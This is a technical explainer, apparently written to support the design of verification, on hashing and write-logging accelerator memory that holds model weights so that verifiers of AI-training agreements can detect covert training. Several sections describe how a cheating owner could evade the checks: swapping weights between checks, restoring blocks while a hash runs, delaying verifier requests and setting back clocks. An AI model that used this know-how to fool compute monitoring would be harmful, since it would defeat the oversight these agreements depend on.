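# Write-protecting and write-logging accelerator memory that holds model weights

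## How weights sit in accelerator memory, and what a verifier wants to know

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training and determine what the model computes. To run a finished model, a company copies its weights into the memory of accelerators, which are chips such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs that can both run and train AI models. Write protection is any mechanism that blocks changes to a region of memory. A write log is a protected record that a region changed, when it changed, or by how much. Both are old computer security tools that could have a new use in agreements to limit AI development. Serving a finished model requires reading the weights constantly but rarely requires changing them, while training rewrites them at every step. So if an outsider could be sure that the weights on some chips had stayed the same, that would be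 some evidence that nobody was training that model there.

### Where the weights are

A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. When the model is not in use, its weights sit in a file on a solid-state drive or a network store. When a server starts up, its software copies the file into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the accelerator's main die. The copy often passes through host memory, the ordinary working memory of the server's CPU. The accelerator then moves the weights in small pieces from HBM to caches on the die, where the arithmetic happens. Those caches hold only tens of megabytes, too little to keep the whole model, so the chip has to read the weights from HBM again every time it runs the model.

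These tiers differ a lot in speed and size. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya puts a read from DRAM, the memory type used in both HBM and host memory, at around 100 nanoseconds, and a small read from one of the fastest data-centre drives at about 3 microseconds. Cankaya estimates that overwriting all the HBM and host memory in a pod, a tightly connected group of accelerators, would take tens of minutes, and overwriting its drives would take hours. Host memory and the drives therefore have plenty of room near the chip for a second set of weights that a check of the HBM would miss.

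Operators also tend to split a model over several chips. If a 70 GB model is split evenly over eight accelerators, each might hold 8.75 GB, either as a slice of every weight matrix or as all the matrices for some consecutive layers. A big service runs many such groups, each with its own full copy. Because no single stretch of memory holds the whole model, a verifier checking HBM needs a reference value for each shard, computed for one particular way of splitting. The loading software may also reorder the bytes or convert the number format to suit the chip, and then the contents of HBM do not match the file on disk even though nobody has done anything wrong.

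### What generating text writes, and what a training step writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip runs a forward pass, in which every layer multiplies its input by that layer's weights and passes the result on. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so each pass reads all 70 GB. At 3.5 terabytes a second, that read takes 20 milliseconds, which limits a single conversation to about 50 tokens a second. Operators generate more tokens per second in total by batching, which uses one read of the weights for many conversations.

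The same pass writes very little. Each layer's intermediate results stay in memory only until the next layer has used them. The key-value cache lasts longer. It stores a record of every token the model has processed, so that the model need not process the whole text again for each new one. If the model has 80 layers and each stores eight "key" vectors and eight "value" vectors of 128 numbers per token, the cache grows by 163,840 numbers per token, or about 164 kilobytes at one byte each. For a single conversation, the chip therefore reads more than 400,000 bytes of weights for every byte it adds to the cache. Batching lowers this ratio because the conversations share the read but each has its own cache, and measured volumes depend on the serving software. None of these writes goes to the weights, so *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) counts them among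 the things that stay static during inference (the running of a finished model), along with the hardware setup, the software versions and the way the model is split over chips.

Training is different by construction. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, divide a training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and a parameter update. The backward pass works out a gradient for each weight, that is, how the model's error would respond if that weight moved slightly. The update then moves the weight against its gradient. In the simplest version

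$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, g$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is a small step size. Applied to the whole model, one step writes new values for all 70 billion weights. It usually writes a good deal more than that. A common recipe with the Adam optimiser, a popular update rule, keeps the weights, their gradients, a high-precision copy of the weights and two running averages, at 16 bytes per weight in total. For this model that is 1.12 terabytes, and the step rewrites nearly all of it.

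Inference therefore writes zero bytes of weights per token, while training that updates the whole model in place writes at least 70 GB per step. Xia and colleagues also describe fine-tuning that changes only a small adapter and leaves the large base model fixed.

### An owner who cheats only unseen, and a verifier who may not look

The demand for this kind of assurance comes from proposals to halt or cap training while letting people keep using existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such an agreement. It forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators must be in a declared facility under continuous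 on-site verification. Monitoring there begins by establishing whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. If the verifying body cannot get enough assurance, the chips must be powered off.

Two parties matter in such a scheme. The owner holds the chips and may want to break the rules. The verifier wants proof that the owner has not. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which each is a state acting together with its companies, and each has excellent hackers. Even so, the owner has one weakness. It wants to stay in the agreement, or at least to look as if it does, and so it cheats only if it expects to stay unseen. Cryptographers call this a covert adversary. Cheating stops paying when

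$$p \cdot C > G$$

with $p$ the chance of detection, $C$ the cost of getting caught and $G$ the gain from cheating. If getting caught would cost twenty times what the cheating brings in, any chance of detection above 5% is enough. Repetition also helps the verifier. A check with a 1% chance of catching any single violation has about a 95% chance of catching an owner who commits 300 of them, provided that the checks are independent.

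The verifier is not allowed to see the weights, which are among the owner's most valuable secrets. Cankaya assumes that the verifier would steal them if it could. In Cankaya's design, the verifier receives only fingerprints of the data and, after an audit, an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

Proposals differ on how much a chip declared for inference should have to show. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the allocation of computing power to training or inference as something inspectors could verify now or soon. Cankaya considers such totals too coarse to stop covert development and wants evidence that identifies every forward pass. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers limiting chips to a list of approved models, but notes that getting a chip to attest which model it is running is hard while AI hardware and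 software remain proprietary. The proposal that comes closest to watching the weights themselves is in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), which describes a tamper-proof processor next to the accelerator that saves snapshots of the accelerator's memory and compares them with the workload the owner declared.

Memory checks also cover only part of the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of computing power from searching for undeclared ones, including data centres that the owner has kept secret. No mechanism inside a declared chip can help with a secret data centre. Even for declared chips, Cankaya would by default rely on network cable taps, which record what moves between machines, rather than on checks of what the machines hold in memory, because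 a device that probes memory has to sit much closer to it and costs more to install. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops an approach in which the taps fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and an auditor can later demand to have the underlying data checked.

No agreement of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), China and the United States agreed in September 2026 on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits training. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who come from both countries and elsewhere, treat verification between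 the two as still needing research, testing and talks with the authorities and industry.

### Hashes, firmware and the root of trust

The fingerprint in these schemes is a hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, often 32 bytes. Anyone who hashes the same 70 GB gets the same 32 bytes, and changing any bit of the input in practice changes the result. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same hash under a good modern function, or to recover a model's weights from their hash. A verifier can therefore record the hash of an approved model when the agreement starts and ask for it again later, without seeing the model. Cryptographers also build fingerprints called commitments, some of which can be opened at chosen positions. As Xia and colleagues explain, the owner can then reveal a few values and prove that they belong to the data behind the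 fingerprint.

If the owner's software computes the hash, it can hash a clean copy of the weights on disk and report the correct value regardless of what is in HBM. The verifier therefore needs the report to come from a part of the machine that the owner does not control.

Chip makers already build something like this. An accelerator contains small controllers that manage its memory, power supply and start-up, and they run low-level code called firmware. The manufacturer usually signs the firmware by attaching a tag that anyone can check but only the holder of the manufacturer's private key can produce. When the chip powers on, a process called secure boot checks these signatures. Code that the factory fixed permanently in the chip runs the first piece of firmware only if its signature is valid. That piece then checks the next one, and so on.

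Attestation lets an outsider learn the result. The device hashes its firmware and settings, and sometimes parts of its memory, then signs a report with a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The verifier supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, so the owner cannot reuse an old report. Confidential computing combines attestation with hardware isolation, which keeps a workload private even from the machine's operator. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that within two to three years, regulators could require attestation that a given output came from a specific model in such an environment. Google and Amazon sell the building blocks, but neither company exposes them in its main service for running AI models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents confidential inference.

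A signed report is only as reliable as the keys and code behind it. The root of trust is the part of the device that the verifier simply has to trust. Scher and Thiergart discuss its failure in chips that attest to their location, where an owner who extracts the private key can make the chip appear to be anywhere. Similarly, an owner with the key could sign a report about weights containing any hash it liked. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's root keys, firmware and resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. It adds that the method works only on particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

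A company that wants to reassure its customers may reasonably trust Nvidia, but it is much harder to ask a rival government to do so. Cankaya thinks it unlikely that either side would trust a commercial vendor to resist foreign states or its own government, and points to an experiment in which researchers hid a flaw in a chip by altering only the chemical doping of the silicon. The change left the layout intact and would have been hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Scher and colleagues are less pessimistic about hardware, but expect on-chip mechanisms to need two to five more years of development before they could withstand a state that cheats covertly. Until then, their draft relies on inspectors on site or on switching the chips off.

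### Three claims in one sentence

"The weights are unchanged" can mean at least three things. Here $W_0$ denotes the approved bytes, and $W(t)$ denotes the bytes that a given region of memory holds at time $t$.

- The endpoint claim: the region held the approved bytes at two moments, so $W(t_1) = W(t_2) = W_0$.
- The continuity claim: it held them the whole time, so $W(t) = W_0$ for every $t$ between $t_1$ and $t_2$.
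- The use claim: every computation that the chip carried out between $t_1$ and $t_2$ took its weights from $W_0$.

Two honestly computed hashes establish the endpoint claim but not the continuity claim, because the owner can swap in other weights after the first hash and restore the approved ones before the second. Establishing continuity does not establish the use claim, because the approved 70 GB can sit untouched in one part of HBM while the chip computes with a different model in another part.

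The use claim does not need continuity either. If something checks the weights each time the chip reads them, what the memory held between reads does not matter, so a verifier who could establish the use claim directly would not need to watch the memory. The claim is hard to establish because it covers every computation. Showing that one computation used the right weights is much easier than showing that the chip did no other computation, which requires a complete account of what the chip was doing.

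*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an auditing system for customers who pay for fine-tuning or inference on someone else's machines. The system makes a related distinction between the integrity of stored data and the correctness of the computation. Matching hashes show that nobody has tampered with the records. To check the computation, the system uses trusted hardware to recompute a block that the customer selects. The paper treats intact records as necessary for this check but not a replacement for it.

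An agreement about training sets rules for the whole chip, but the continuity claim covers only one region of its memory. The claim looks like the natural target because a training run has to keep changing the weights.

### Preventing a change and detecting one

A mechanism can prevent changes to the weights, as a read-only setting on a region of memory does, or make sure that the verifier finds out about them, as a hash or a write log does.

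Prevention would be stronger than detection against an owner who does not mind getting caught. But a good enough chance of detection deters a covert owner, so the verifier may not need to make changes impossible. Prevention also still requires reporting. A remote verifier cannot tell whether a lock is on, so it needs an attestation that the lock was on and stayed on, which again requires a root of trust. And because models have to be loaded, there must be some way to unlock the region. Whoever can unlock it for a legitimate load can also unlock it for other purposes.

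Detection requires a record that the owner cannot erase or edit, and somebody has to decide what a discrepancy means. If software overwrites bytes with identical ones, a write log records the event but the hash stays the same, whereas a stray particle that flips a bit changes the hash without creating a log entry. A mismatch alone does not show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray or a software bug, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A verifier that excuses every mismatch as a fault lets the owner pass off cheating as error, but if it treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms soon end the agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand for its typical errors and agreeing on a procedure of stepwise disclosure that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

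### The writes that any scheme must allow

Memory that holds weights in an honest inference service is not quite read-only. Its contents change for at least the following reasons.

- Software loads a model. This fills the whole region, sometimes after clearing it first, and may involve converting the number format on the way.
- The operator replaces a model with a newer approved version, or with a different model because demand has shifted. Part of the old region may then go to the key-value cache, which changes all the time.
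- Shards move. After a chip fails, or when the operator decides to split the model over sixteen chips instead of eight, each region ends up with a different part of the same model. Every regional hash changes even though the model has not.
- Experts come and go. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of weights, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. An operator who is short of HBM can keep the idle experts in host memory and copy them in when the model calls for them. Here writes to weight memory are part of ordinary text generation and can happen many times a second.
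- The hardware repairs errors. Accelerator memory commonly carries extra check bits. With these the memory controller can correct a flipped bit and write the right value back, or move data from a failing row of cells to a spare one.

Forbidding all writes would therefore stop the service, and merely counting them would give the verifier too many innocent events to sort through, especially where experts move in and out of memory. Checking the content of each write is more workable. Loading, moving, paging and repairing weights all write bytes that already existed and could have been hashed in advance, by shard or by expert. A training step writes values that did not exist until the step ran, so a list of approved hashes could not already contain them. Replacing the weights with a newer version is harder to handle, because whoever adds the new hash to the list has to be satisfied that the training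 that produced that version was allowed.

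## The gap between checking the weights and using them

A hash of the weights describes memory at the moment of hashing, but the computation that a verifier cares about happens later. Security engineers call the interval between the two the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. An owner can run undeclared weights during this gap and still pass every check by overwriting the approved weights after each check and restoring them shortly before the next.

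Ordinary software leaves a gap between checking the weights and using them even when nobody means to cheat. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) describe the usual practice, in which the server's CPU hashes a model and then sends it to the GPU. Nothing checks the bytes that reach the GPU. The CPU's hash can also take several minutes for a 100 GB model. They propose having the GPU hash the weights where it will use them. This removes the gap between CPU and GPU, but an owner in control of the machine could still change the weights in HBM just after the GPU hashes them.

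Much of the thinking about this gap comes from research on small embedded devices such as sensors and fire alarms, where the adversary is malware. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, point out that a check on request cannot detect malware that leaves the device before the check and returns afterwards. Undeclared weights could be removed and reloaded in the same way. However, small malware can erase itself almost instantly, whereas weights take up gigabytes and need time to move. The owner of an accelerator also has physical possession of the chip, an advantage that malware lacks.

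### How long it takes to put the weights back

The time needed to restore the approved weights is their size divided by the bandwidth of the route they take. For the 70 GB model, the peak rates of two Nvidia accelerators, the H100 and the newer B200, give these times:

| Where the approved copy waits | Route into place | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory | PCIe 5.0, the link to the CPU, at 64 GB/s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
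| Another accelerator | NVLink, the link between accelerators, at 450 GB/s (H100) or 900 GB/s (B200) in each direction | 0.16 s | 0.08 s |
| Elsewhere in the same HBM | Memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s (H100) or 8 TB/s (B200) | 0.04 s | 0.02 s |

The last row is based on 140 GB of traffic because a copy within HBM reads and writes every byte. An H100's 80 GB of HBM could not hold two full copies of this model, but it could easily hold two copies of an 8.75 GB shard. Splitting the model across eight chips, each with its own links, divides every time in the table by eight. Real copies run somewhat below peak rates, and chips with faster links need less time.

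An owner who trains between checks has more data to move. The training state described earlier, at 16 bytes per weight, takes up 140 GB per chip when split across eight chips, and saving it to host memory over PCIe takes about 2.2 seconds. PCIe can send and receive at the same time, so the chip can load the approved shard while it saves the training state.

A second or two of warning is therefore enough even over the slowest route, and a few hundredths of a second can be enough over the fastest. A published schedule gives the owner days of warning.

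### Memory that changes while the hash is running

Hashing takes time too, and memory can change before it finishes. *Temporal Consistency of Integrity-Ensuring Computations and Applications to Embedded Systems Security* (Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) calls a hash temporally consistent if it matches what the memory held at some single moment. In the paper's tests on a small single-board computer, hashing took about 0.9 seconds for 100 MB and 14 seconds for 2 GB. If software can write to the memory during those 14 seconds, the hash may not match what the memory held at any one moment.

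With weights, an owner can exploit this gap in two ways. First, if the hash goes through memory in order, the owner can restore each block just before the hash reaches it. This requires almost no warning of the check, and copying only has to be faster than hashing. A CPU that takes three minutes to hash 100 GB processes about 0.6 GB a second, roughly a hundredth of what PCIe can deliver. Second, the owner can keep undeclared data in the checked region throughout the check. Once the hash has covered the first half, the owner moves the undeclared data there from the second half and restores the second half before the hash reaches it.

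The simplest remedy is to freeze the device so that nothing else runs until the hash is complete. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) describes this as the solution for low-end devices that cannot lock memory. It works on a device with one processor, but Carpent and colleagues warn that when several processors share the memory, one can write while another is hashing. In an accelerator server, the host CPU, the network card and neighbouring accelerators may all be able to write to HBM directly, so the freeze has to block outside writes as well as stop the accelerator's own cores.

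Locking makes memory temporarily read-only while other work continues. Carpent and colleagues compared several ways of doing it:

- Lock the whole region when the hash starts and release it all when the hash ends. The contents cannot change in between.
- Lock the whole region at the start but release each block once the hash has covered it. The result then matches the memory at the start.
- Lock each block only when the hash reaches it, and release everything at the end. The result matches the memory at the end, so data that the owner removed after the hash began can escape.
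- Lock the region just long enough to copy it, then hash the copy. This frees the original quickly but needs as much spare memory as the region occupies.

The third option is unsuitable for verifying weights because it lets the owner restore blocks before they are hashed. The first two seem to add little running time. In tests on another small board, locking added less than 0.1% once the memory pages were 1 MB or larger, while copying added about 8%. A long lock is dangerous in a fire alarm, which may need to write to its memory at any moment. An inference chip only needs to read its weights, so it could keep generating text while they were locked, as long as nobody was loading or moving a model.

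Another approach is to leave the memory open and hash its blocks in a secret random order. Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices*, consider malware that fills one block and knows how many blocks the hash has covered, but not which. Its best strategy is to jump to a random block after every step. With $n$ blocks it survives each step with probability $1 - 1/n$, and the whole pass with probability

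$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

Fourteen independent passes bring the chance of escape below one in a million. Data that fills ten blocks escapes only if all ten blocks do, so its chance of escaping even a single pass is about $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000. Undeclared weights would normally fill far more than ten blocks.

Hashing memory blocks in a shuffled order does not detect malware that erases itself as soon as the hash begins. It is better at detecting changed weights, because the owner cannot restore them instantly. Suppose the hash begins without warning and reads ten blocks, evenly spaced in time, while the owner is still restoring the weights. A tenth of the blocks are back in place at the first read, two tenths at the second, and so on. The owner avoids detection only if all ten reads hit restored blocks, which has a probability of $10!/10^{10}$, or about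 0.04%. But if the owner finishes restoring the weights before the hash begins, neither shuffling the order nor locking or freezing the memory helps.

### Shavit's random snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses that last problem by making the time of the check on each chip unpredictable. The paper, whose title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, proposes a way to find large training runs that break agreed rules. This was the founding proposal for monitoring weights in accelerator memory, and later work still builds on it.

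1. At every clock cycle there is a very small, fixed probability that the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes it.
2. The firmware sends a copy of the chip's weight shard, $\omega$, to the host CPU, which saves it in storage that the owner controls.
3. The firmware computes the hash $h = \mathcal{H}(\omega)$, using the accelerator's own processors for speed.
4. The firmware either stores $h$ on the chip, in permanent memory that only the firmware can write, or signs $h$ and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it sends the hash, the chip stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.
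5. Later the verifier obtains $h$ and asks the owner for the matching shard. The owner cannot substitute another one, because its hash would differ.

For a chip that was training, the shard means little by itself, so the owner must account for it with a training transcript, which consists of the training settings, the data in order and a series of saved weights. The verifier first receives only hashes of these. The parties then rerun selected segments on a cluster that both trust and check that the results nearly match the saved weights. The owner knows the true transcript and may use more computing power to forge another than the original run used. Shavit leaves detecting such forgeries securely and efficiently as an open problem.

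Inference is an easier case, which Shavit mentions only in a footnote. The verifier can compare $h$ with a list of hashes of approved shards and needs no transcript if it finds a match. This would suit the kind of agreement Scher describes, in which declared chips may run existing models but not carry out large-scale training.

The firmware must also know where the weights are, since different programs put them in different places. Shavit suggests that the firmware log the region the owner claims to be using, along with the compiled code, so that the verifier can later check the claim against the code. A stricter version lets the chip run only code that a trusted server has approved and signed in advance. Without a measure like these, the owner could point the firmware at an idle copy of the approved model.

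The verifier also has to trust the firmware. Shavit wants chips to accept only signed firmware that takes the snapshots, and to refuse older versions that do not. Nvidia once used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. A state with unlimited physical access or the chip maker's help could still defeat the protection. Shavit therefore adds physical inspections of randomly chosen chips, reasoning that most hardware attacks leave damage an inspector can find. A register of who owns each chip prevents owners from hiding chips from the random selection.

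Scher and Thiergart rate on-chip weight logging as medium in feasibility and expect it to take one to five years. They think it may be worth attempting even on existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware mechanisms for checking compliance with treaties and regulations, still lists Shavit's scheme as an option.

### Why the chip has to pick the moment

If the firmware took its snapshots on a schedule, the owner could swap in approved weights just before each one. Random timing prevents this only if the owner cannot learn the times in advance. In *ERASMUS*, the device computes the time of its next check from a secret key, and no other software can read the timer. The design can also set a minimum and maximum interval between checks. But an owner who notices a check, perhaps because the chip paused, could then cheat safely until the minimum interval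 has passed. Shavit's constant probability per clock cycle leaves no such safe period, because the chance of a check in the next second doesn't depend on when the last one happened.

The device's clock also needs protection. Carpent and colleagues describe an attack in which malware is present during a check, deletes the record that would reveal it, sets the clock back and leaves. When the clock reaches the time of that check again, the device repeats it on clean memory, so the history looks complete.

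Shavit finds the same weakness in having the verifier request snapshots at random moments, which would reduce the number of snapshots taken. The request has to pass through the owner's network and server before it reaches the chip, and the owner can delay it while putting the approved weights back. Encrypting the request would not help if the arrival of any message from the verifier served as a warning.

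A deadline for the answer would help a little. If the hash took 0.05 seconds and the round trip 0.1, the verifier could reject any answer that took longer than half a second. That would catch an owner who restored all 70 GB over PCIe, but not one who restored it over NVLink, copied it from a spare in HBM, or restored an eighth of the model to each of eight chips. A much tighter deadline would produce false alarms whenever the network was slow. Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues also consider timing-based attestation unsuitable over networks with fluctuating delays.

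Another problem with letting a chip choose when to run its checks is that the verifier may not notice a missing report. If a check catches undeclared weights, the owner can block the report and later blame a broken chip. Carpent and colleagues describe a scheme called SeED that addresses this. A dedicated circuit starts each check at a time hidden from all the software on the device. The verifier has a copy of the random seed that determines those times, so it knows when to expect a report. If accelerators used this scheme, anyone who stole the seed from the verifier would also know when the checks were coming.

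### The chance that a random check finds a change

Random checks give the verifier a probability in place of the continuity claim. Let $f$ be the average number of checks per day on a chip, and let $d$ be the total number of days for which the checked region holds undeclared weights. Divide that time into $n$ very short intervals. Each contains a check with probability $fd/n$, so the chance that none of them does is

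$$\left(1-\frac{fd}{n}\right)^n \longrightarrow e^{-fd}$$

as $n$ grows. The probability of detection is therefore

$$P = 1 - e^{-fd}$$

This assumes that the owner cannot predict the checks, that each check hashes the right region consistently, and that the result reaches the verifier.

If the verifier checks once every ten days on average ($f = 0.1$), an owner who keeps undeclared weights in place for 30 days has a 95% chance of being detected. The chance falls to 63% for ten days, 9.5% for one day, and 0.4% for one hour. A 95% chance requires about three expected checks during the cheating, so detecting a single hour of it would require a check every 20 minutes on average.

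### Inspecting only some of the chips

Shavit's own calculation is more demanding, because it assumes that the verifier learns what a chip has logged only by inspecting it physically. The verifier then depends on two pieces of luck. The inspector has to pick a chip that took part in the forbidden run, and that chip has to have taken a snapshot during it. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

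$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}, \qquad q = \left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right)\cdot\frac{H}{aTC}$$

where

- $s$ is the number of chips inspected per period,
- $p$ is the probability of detection that the verifier wants,
- $q$ is the chance that one randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence,
- $H$ is the size of the training run in FLOP,
- $a$ is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform per day,
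- $T$ is the length of the run in days,
- $C$ is the number of chips that the owner has,
- $f$ is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and
- $T_m$ is the length of a monitoring period in days.

The run needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips, so $H/(aTC)$ is the minimum share of the owner's chips that take part. Multiplying this share by $1 - e^{-fT_m}$, the detection rule from above applied to one monitoring period, gives $q$. The logarithms convert $q$ into the number of draws needed, and $T_m/T$ spreads those draws over the monitoring periods in the run.

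Shavit's results include PaLM, a Google language model that took $2.56 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. At the H100's rate of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, this is 29,600 chip-days, or about 990 chips for 30 days. If the owner has 100,000 chips, each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of detecting the training run, inspectors must examine about 245 chips every 30 days, or 2,980 a year. If the owner has 10 million chips, they must examine 299,000 a year, because the same run is much harder to find among more chips.

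The guarantee strictly covers only runs of at least $2H$ FLOP. A snapshot from the first $H$ FLOP does not prove that the run exceeded the limit, since the owner could have stopped in time, so the evidence has to come from later computation. Shavit notes that a verifier can compensate by halving the threshold.

Shavit also estimates how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. Finding a run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Treating all the world's chips as a single stock also deals with owners who collude by each contributing a few chips to a shared run.

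### Short bursts and many chips

Under the detection formula, the chance of catching an owner who cheats depends only on the total time $d$ spent cheating, not on how that time is divided. An owner could train in one-hour bursts and restore the approved weights after each one, since swapping takes only a few seconds. But if it needs 720 hours of training, it faces the same 95% chance of detection in 720 bursts as in one stretch. Bursts do help an owner who can predict the checks or who needs very little time in total.

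Spreading the work over more chips does not help evade detection either, provided the verifier receives every chip's reports. When $N$ chips each hold undeclared weights for $d$ days, the detection probability is $1 - e^{-fNd}$, so an hour on 720 chips carries the same risk as 30 days on one. Large runs are therefore easy to catch. The verifier would have a 95% chance of detecting a run the size of PaLM's even if each chip took only one snapshot every 27 years on average. A run of $10^{22}$ FLOP, the monitoring threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, takes at least 116 H100-days. With $f = 0.1$ snapshots per chip per day, its chance of escaping detection is about 1 in 100,000.

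If the verifier inspects only a sample of chips, spreading the work over more chips makes the owner more likely to be caught. In the PaLM example, around 940 of the 990 chips would hold an incriminating snapshot after 30 days. If the owner instead used ten times as many chips for three days each, about 2,560 chips, or 26% of them, would hold one. The 245 inspections would then detect the run with a probability of 99.8%. Shavit proves in general that using more chips for less time cannot reduce the chance of detection. Using fewer chips for longer reduces it by less than 5%, even for a run that lasts a hundred times as long, because the verifier gets more rounds of inspection.

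Small changes to a model are much harder to catch. Fine-tuning on eight chips for ten hours takes 3.3 chip-days. If each chip takes 0.1 snapshots per day and every report reaches the verifier, the chance of detecting it is 28%. One snapshot per chip per day would raise that to 96%, but would mean ten times as much hashing and interrupted work.

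## Hashing the weights again: on a schedule, at random, or without pause

Frequent checks leave an owner less time to cheat, but each one uses time on an expensive chip. How often a verifier can reasonably check depends on how fast the chip can hash its weights and whether it has to hash all of them each time.

### Splitting the work with a Merkle tree

Ordinary hash functions process a file in sequence. SHA-256, a widely used standard, takes in 64 bytes at a time and mixes them with the result of the previous step, so each step must wait for the one before it. A 70 GB file needs more than a billion of these steps. Because they can't run in parallel, an accelerator with thousands of arithmetic units could use only a tiny fraction of those units.

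A Merkle tree removes this bottleneck. The chip cuts the data into blocks and hashes each one independently. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any bit of the data changes the hash of its block and every hash on the path from there to the root. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, 70 GB makes about 8.5 million blocks and needs 24 rounds of pairing. The pairing adds less than 1% to the data the chip has to hash.

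With the tree, the chip also has to recompute only 24 hashes when one block changes legitimately, instead of rehashing every block. This helps when a server moves experts in and out of memory. A checking device that stores only the root can test any single block if someone supplies the 24 neighbouring hashes along its path (768 bytes in total). The root differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the owner and verifier have to agree beforehand on the hash function, the block size and the order of the blocks.

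### Hashing on the accelerator

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) builds such a tree on Nvidia GPUs. The software is meant to let people who download a model confirm that it is the one its publisher signed. Each GPU thread hashes one 8,192-byte block, and a second program combines the results.

Hashing is harder because PyTorch, the software library Gan and Ghodsi used to load the models, scatters a model's layers across GPU memory. They tried copying all the layers into one continuous stretch before hashing them, hashing each layer separately, and hashing everything in place using a table of addresses. Copying needs as much spare memory as the model occupies, which was 8.6 GB in their tests of GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. The in-place method needed only 54 MB for the same model and was the fastest in most tests. Copying would rarely be an option on an inference chip,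 which has little memory to spare.

On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, in-place hashing was 11 to 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on a 64-core CPU. The smallest gain came with SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, and the largest with SHA-3 on GPT2-XL. Four different Nvidia GPUs produced identical hashes, so a verifier would not need a separate reference value for each. But the largest model tested was about an eighth the size of the 70 GB example, and none of the chips was as recent as the H100. The code runs only on Nvidia GPUs, and Gan and Ghodsi expect specialised chips such as Google's TPUs to rely on the CPU for hashing.

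Spoczynski and Melara designed a similar system for Intel GPUs, with a mode for models too big for one chip's memory. They say hashing a 100 GB model takes seconds, and one of their example commands rechecks a running model every 30 seconds. They also mention less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean hashing more than a terabyte a second, well above the speeds others have measured. Their sample PyTorch code is also flawed because it hashes the model file and then reads it from disk again to load it, so the bytes it loads may not be the ones it hashed.

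### What a full pass costs

To hash the weights, the chip has to read them at least once. At the H100's peak of 3.35 TB/s, reading 70 GB takes 21 milliseconds. A pass every minute would use about 0.035% of the memory bandwidth, and a pass every second about 2%.

Real hashing is slower because it takes many operations per byte. Xia and colleagues measured this on an A100, the predecessor of the H100. The chip copied data at about 1.36 TB/s, but BLAKE3, a fast modern hash function, used only 12% of that bandwidth because the chip couldn't issue load instructions fast enough. At that rate, roughly 160 GB/s, hashing 70 GB takes 0.43 seconds.

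Software that doesn't hash in parallel is far slower still. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) ran language models on a server with an H100 and Intel's confidential-computing hardware. One SHA-256 pass over a model with 7 to 9 billion weights took 58 to 65 seconds. If each weight took two bytes, the rate was about 0.27 GB/s.

| Hashing method | Rate | Time for 70 GB | Share of chip time at one pass a minute | Share at one pass a second |
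|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and He, SHA-256 in sequence | 0.27 GB/s | about 4 minutes | not possible | not possible |
| Xia and colleagues, BLAKE3 on an A100 | 160 GB/s | 0.43 s | 0.7% | 43% |
| Limit set by the H100's memory | 3,350 GB/s | 0.021 s | 0.035% | 2% |

A full pass every minute is therefore practical with good software, but one every second is not, at least if a single chip has to hash all 70 GB. The H100 would probably hash faster than the A100, but not by enough to reach the limit in the last row.

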